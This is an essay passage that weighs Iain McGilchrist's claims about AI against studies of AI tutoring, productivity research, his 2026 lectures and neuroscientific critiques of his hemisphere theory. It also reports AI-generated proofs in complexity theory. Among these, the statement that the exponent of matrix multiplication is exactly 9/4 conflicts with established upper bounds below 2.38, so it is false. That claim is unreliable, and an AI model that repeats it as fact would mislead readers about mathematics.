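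At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates in the autumn of 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI assistant to their course sites. Where sections of the same course could be compared, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Recorded participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to college.

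In Sierra Leone, the AI was part of a lesson that a teacher had planned. Students in Maryland could open their AI tool through an optional link, and by default it answered questions outright. About 74 per cent of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent were for practice and test preparation, and under 1 per cent were for comments on the student's own work.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, gives a strong reason to doubt that quick answers made the Maryland students do worse. Only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever used the assistant, and some 40 per cent of those used it in only one session. If the harm came only from using it, each user would have had to lose around two standard deviations or more, roughly a fall from the middle of the class to the bottom few per cent. That isn't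 believable for a tool used so little. Either access did harm by some other route or the estimate is badly off. Bartanen also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, so the trial provides little evidence about AI tutoring as such.

Other evidence gives a better reason to think a teacher's direction matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI for their courses. Their students gained 0.32 standard deviations on tests that AI could not help with, typically supervised paper exams. So the benefit is not confined to places short of qualified teachers, such as Sierra Leone. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of 6,000 pupils in Arizona, also led by Liu, in which teachers chose the problems and an AI tutor helped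 pupils through them. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics, though this may be because keener pupils practised more.

These results fit McGilchrist's preference for trusting able professionals rather well, since the gains came where teachers decided what the AI was for, but they don't fit a general warning that AI weakens learning. *StudentBench* (2026) is harder to reconcile with his views, because students randomly assigned to AI or human tutors made equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. He could fairly answer that an exam score measures a small part of what a good teacher passes on, but the study makes it harder to argue that people need a human teacher for that part.

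### Who gets the time

McGilchrist complains that automated phone lines save firms wages but take up hours of their customers' time. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a different arrangement, in which an AI assistant helped call-centre workers deal with customers, whereas McGilchrist's phone menu replaces the workers. Shen and Tamkin report that the assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved by 15 per cent on average, and that less experienced workers tended to gain most.

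The study therefore shows that AI can speed up service without removing the person, but it doesn't refute his complaint about firms that do remove the person. The number of resolved issues measures what the firm gets done, but not how long customers spent looking for a number to call. And if beginners gain most from the assistant, the people whose output rises fastest are also those still learning the job, which prompted Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

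Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found an average reported saving of nearly seven hours a week from using AI, most of which went back into research. The average rests on the scientists' own estimates and covers only those who reported a net saving, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. Among the scientists who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking the AI's output.

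Even if this finding is greatly overstated, it counts against any general claim that machines waste people's time. AI's effect on the breadth of scientists' thinking is less clear. Scientists reported more insights from across different fields, which sounds like the broad attention McGilchrist values, but they also reported a tilt towards safer questions.

His phone-menu argument works better as a point about who saves time and who loses out. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomised trial in which students found classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important when their teachers used AI. In a 2023 study that *PAUSE* describes, AI made email replies more polished and more uniformly positive, but recipients who suspected its use trusted the sender less. In Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely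 than classmates who didn't to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. None of this measures resonance in McGilchrist's sense, but it does suggest that people care whether someone has taken trouble over them, and that counting the hours saved can miss this.

### From individual users to a culture

A randomised trial compares people who have something with people who don't. It can show that people fail to develop a skill when they use AI in a particular way, as it did with the programmers. McGilchrist's largest claim has no comparison group because it concerns surroundings that everyone shares. Liu and colleagues faced a version of this problem, since students without the course assistant could presumably use ChatGPT whenever they liked. In a passage Bartanen quotes, they caution that readers must take "the broader AI environment" into account.

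Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep their control group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. These were crowd workers doing online tasks, and they had an ordinary reason to take shortcuts, though McGilchrist might see in the result a culture that can no longer stop using the machine.

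Records that span many years come closer to the evidence McGilchrist needs. *PAUSE* cites a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exchanges between students and a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This is a worrying change in how a large group of people studies, but it does not necessarily mean that they have begun to see the world as a collection of parts.

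To find out whether broad attention has declined in people generally, researchers would need to repeat the same test over decades, in places that took up AI at different times. They could model it on the experiment with photographs of Japanese and American streets, which measured how much context people noticed. Even a clear decline would not show that AI was the cause, since hurry, city life or smartphones might produce the same result. Linking the decline to the hemispheres would take separate evidence that noticing context depends on the right hemisphere in the way McGilchrist says it does.

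## The lectures of 2026 and the dispute over the science

In "Resist the Machine Apocalypse", McGilchrist expected AI to be an enormous help if people used it wisely. But in the 2026 Boyle Lecture, part of a London series on science and religion, he asked why anyone would want it at all, given the risks. He suggested that AI might be the left hemisphere's greatest push for unlimited power, and therefore its last. He argued that people need more wisdom.

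*Raging against the machine* (Frymann Rouch, 2024), an interview for The Tablet, a Catholic weekly, helps to explain the change. It reports McGilchrist's view that the opposite of life is mechanism, not death. He says that people are coming to think of themselves as machine-like and are losing their wonder and humility. He does not mention AI. He now blames hubris, and his remedy is worship of the sacred. People can correct careless use of a technology by learning to use it better, but if the trouble is pride, a machine that works better may make things worse.

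His audiences may explain some of the difference. The essay began as a talk to the AI industry, while the Boyle Lecture is for people interested in religion. He has not withdrawn his approval of AI for technical problems in medicine. In April 2026 he said on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens, that he could not have written his long books without the internet.

### Knowledge, attention and freedom

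McGilchrist complained to Hagens that English has one verb for two kinds of knowing. French has *savoir* for knowing a fact and *connaître* for knowing something from experience. He and AI both know in the first sense that Paris is the capital of France, but he also knows Paris in the second sense because he lived there for several years. He thinks AI can never have this kind of knowledge, since it has no body, no emotions and no death to think about.

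McGilchrist thinks AI gets no closer to understanding, however well it imitates what a person would say. He compares its progress to lengthening a line, which is no nearer infinity at billions of miles than at an inch. But this comparison assumes that understanding lies infinitely far from anything a machine does, which is what he has to show. His Paris example is better because in it he names something the machine lacks, though it applies to less than he suggests, since a great deal of useful work needs only *savoir*.

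In the Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist calls attention a moral act because he thinks it affects both what people find and what comes into being. He likes to cite an experiment in which viewers count the passes in a basketball video and many miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Michael Reiss, a science education specialist who wrote a response to the lecture, admits that he missed the gorilla too, though he counted the passes correctly.

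The gorilla experiment shows that narrow attention hides things, so it is reasonable to hold people partly responsible for how they attend. It doesn't show that attention changes the thing itself, because the gorilla was there all along. McGilchrist's warnings about AI depend only on the claim that narrow attention hides things, but his theology depends on attention changing the thing itself, since he thinks reality comes about through a kind of calling and answering between people and the world.

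Freedom of thought is the other new theme. In 2024 McGilchrist feared governments that watch people, but he now also fears that people will lose the ability to choose for themselves. In March 2026 he gave the opening talk at a conference at Duke University. Duke University's *Cognitive Liberty* lists its title as "Born Free, but Everywhere - Suddenly - in Chains", an adaptation of Rousseau. By his own summary, he first argued that human choices are not fully determined, then named the threats to free choice, some political and some "AI induced".

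He returned to the subject in May at Ralston College, an American liberal arts college. The college's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Iain McGilchrist* (2026) describes a lecture that ranged from quantum physics and free will to education and totalitarianism. At the same event he debated the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who looks for simple computational rules that underlie nature's complexity. McGilchrist maintained that there is more to reality than computation, according to *AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026).

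The practical part of his argument does not depend on this physics. He told Hagens that people's attention follows what they value, and that companies keep taking it to sell them things. People who never get their attention back have little chance to decide what they value. Even someone who believes every choice has prior causes can object to that. But the argument is about advertising and phones at least as much as AI. When Hagens asked what heavy use of AI does to the brain, McGilchrist answered with research on children and teenagers who use phones and social media.

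### Silence, slowness and a shared tradition

In 2024 his advice was largely about institutions, which he said should trust able people and monitor them less. His advice in 2026 starts with silence. He thinks people should slow down and allow themselves time that looks unproductive, because insight comes to those who have stopped filling every moment. He describes prayer as a form of listening and quotes St Francis's advice to ask for nothing.

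Over the past year or so, he has also become convinced that private practice is not enough, because people who meditate alone still live in a culture that pulls them the other way. He wants small communities that grow their own food, look after one another and are founded on something sacred. He thinks most people will struggle to change without returning to an authentic spiritual tradition, which in English-speaking countries will usually mean Christianity. He cites an American town where Italian immigrants kept up their old communal life and had low rates of physical and mental illness, although they smoked, drank and were often obese.

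That example supports the case for close communities, but it can't separate the benefits of religion from those of shared meals and nearby relatives. McGilchrist also doesn't explain how such communities would restrain an AI company or a surveillance state. He hopes that a few per cent of people living differently will influence the rest, and he thinks the communities might survive if civilisation began to collapse. He does not welcome a collapse, because he has children and grandchildren and expects it to bring great violence.

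Reiss applies the theory to schools and warns against assigning science to the left hemisphere and religion to the right. Pupils who discuss genetically modified organisms or the best way to generate electricity need to combine scientific facts with ethics, economics and politics to reach an answer they can defend. Reiss links the detailed knowledge mainly with the left hemisphere and the synthesis mainly with the right. He also welcomes a shift in English religious education, where pupils are now more likely to study at least two major religions, with some sociology and ethics.

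Reiss concedes that these reforms did not come from McGilchrist's work, and teachers could defend them without mentioning the brain. They also fit awkwardly with McGilchrist's new remedies. A lesson that compares two religions gives pupils *savoir*, whereas he wants people to know a tradition by living in it.

### The claim that machines produce only the mediocre

On The Great Simplification, McGilchrist said that machines can do mediocre work, but that only "a real living, imaginative human being" can do better. Mathematics is a fair test of this claim because he also said that nobody can do it properly without imagination. He reasoned that great mathematicians often sense where an answer lies before they can justify it.

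On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, called the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both combine all the products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all.

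The minus signs allow shortcuts, so the work of computing the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size, *n*. Valiant conjectured that no combination of additions and multiplications gives such a shortcut for the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof puts the minimum number of operations at 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. He calls it the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require.

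Researchers had developed geometric complexity theory partly to answer this question, but neither proof uses it. Another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson (2026), notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs end with diagonalisation, an old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. The next day OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that some colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2.

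These results refute McGilchrist's claim about what machines can produce. They also refute his statement in the Boyle Lecture that AI merely carries out known procedures faster, since nobody knew a procedure for proving VP ≠ VNP. He can reply that a human posed the question and humans built the machines, but he said that going beyond the mediocre takes a living person, and the machines did the part that people had failed to do for more than four decades. Either AI has mathematical imagination or mathematics can be done without it. If he defines imagination so that only a living being can have it, he can no longer use its absence to predict what machines will fail to do.

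AI still fails at most hard problems. OpenAI's systems settled 372 major open problems in a single release in October, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that they solved under 10 per cent of the problems they received. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he predicts that P versus NP, the most famous question in his field, needs techniques that AI won't invent on its own. This is a specialist's version of McGilchrist's claim, but it doesn't give people a clear advantage over AI, because Fortnow thinks the problem is far out of their reach too. He also admits that in 2022 he did not foresee AI finding proofs within five years.

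The proofs do little to weaken McGilchrist's distinction between performance and understanding. Both have versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step and can certify a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians have begun to make the same distinction when they judge one another. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Committees would have little need for more thorough tests if writing a paper still proved that its author understood it.

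But McGilchrist told Hagens that, "by definition", AI can never know anything from the inside, so no proof, however original, could count against him. This protects his view of understanding, but it also means the view can't predict how capable machines will become. His fear of their power doesn't depend on their understanding anything, and the events of November support it.

### Spezio's critique and the replies

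In May 2026, Michael Spezio, a neuroscientist at Scripps College in California and a Presbyterian minister, argued in *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain* that the lecture's account of minds and brains "borders on pseudoscience" and sometimes crosses into it. His most basic objection is that McGilchrist describes two kinds of attention without saying how to measure them or what evidence would count against the theory.

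Spezio also thinks the evidence contradicts McGilchrist's account of the hemispheres where researchers can test it. In the Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist says that the right hemisphere understands metaphor while the left takes things literally. Spezio cites a 2018 study by Cardillo, McQuire and Chatterjee, who compared patients with damage to one side of the brain. Every patient who had particular trouble with metaphor had damage on the left. He also cites Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 pooled 30 brain-imaging studies with 480 participants and found five regions that were active when people understood metaphors, all in the left hemisphere.

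Spezio accuses McGilchrist of dismissing brain scans while treating studies of brain damage as privileged evidence. According to Spezio, McGilchrist relies on a 2004 paper by Rorden and Karnath, but they concluded that the two methods complement each other. Spezio adds that the lecture leaves out how developers build AI systems, from the initial training on huge amounts of data to the later training and the methods that models use while answering, so the "machines" it describes match no current design. November's proofs make this omission look more serious, because anyone who wants to say what machines can't do needs to know something about how they work.

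In a reply to Spezio, the psychologist and theologian Fraser Watts accepts Spezio's summary of the scans and reports McGilchrist's answer to it. Scans record blood flow while people perform a task, and McGilchrist says his theory concerns how each hemisphere approaches a task, not which tasks it can do. But he doesn't keep to this answer, which weakens it. In the Boyle Lecture he cites activity in the right hemisphere during sudden insight and meditation as evidence for his view, and his statement about metaphor is also a claim about what each hemisphere can do.

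Studies of brain damage give McGilchrist better evidence. He says he has examined about 25 delusional syndromes, and that all but one occur always or much more often after damage to the right hemisphere. Watts agrees that such studies generally support him, and thinks the metaphor study may call for refining the theory rather than abandoning it. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs speech, however, which can make a delusion harder to detect. Even so, a pattern this strong would suggest that the right hemisphere helps people check their beliefs, though it would not show that healthy people in a modern office have stopped using that hemisphere.

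McGilchrist had faced similar objections in 2013, when he and Malik debated *The Master and His Emissary* in *Split Brain, Split Views*. He argued then that a few contrary studies cannot overturn a sound generalisation. Iceland is colder than Indonesia, he wrote, even though the coldest place in Indonesia is colder than the warmest place in Iceland. That is fair, but people can compare the two countries with thermometers, and Spezio's complaint is that McGilchrist has no equivalent way to measure attention.

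Malik objected to the theory as a causal explanation of history, though not as a metaphor, and pointed out that people, not hemispheres, are aware of things. McGilchrist replied that writing about hemispheres as if they were people was convenient shorthand, and that brain and world shape each other.

McGilchrist has been less patient with some later critics. In *The laziness of the left hemisphere mindset*, he answers one by citing the thousands of papers behind his books, which is a reasonable response to a sweeping dismissal. He then suggests that, if he is right, people committed to a mechanistic view of science will have rigid minds that no argument can change. A theory that predicts its own rejection can be used to dismiss any critic, including one who has found a real mistake.

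### The warnings without the hemispheres

In the same article, McGilchrist reprints with approval an essay by the writer Matt Whiteley. Whiteley argues that the case about culture would hold even if everything McGilchrist says about the hemispheres were false.

Most of the practical warnings don't depend on McGilchrist's account of the hemispheres. A firm can save wages at its customers' expense, a beginner can fail to learn a skill and a government can spy on its citizens, whatever each hemisphere does. Companies can capture people's attention without favouring either side of the brain. The difference between knowing a fact about Paris and having lived there doesn't depend on anatomy either.

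If Whiteley is right, McGilchrist's larger claims would lose their scientific support. In the Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist says that brain science at last allows people to choose between rival pictures of reality, because it shows which hemisphere is more reliable. Without that ranking, he would have to defend his picture by philosophical argument alone, as others did before him. He could no longer say that science favours the way of attending that he thinks religion requires. Nor could he present his comparison of modern society to patients with brain damage as literally true, and "the left hemisphere's last push" would be only a figure of speech for human ambition.

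Watts suggests treating the theory as psychology and dropping the anatomy. He sees much support for some distinction between two basic modes of thought. His compromise would preserve the warning that people can rely too heavily on narrow attention, but it would not answer Spezio's objection about measurement. Psychologists would still have to define the two modes precisely enough to tell which one someone was using, and then show that the broader mode leads to better judgments.
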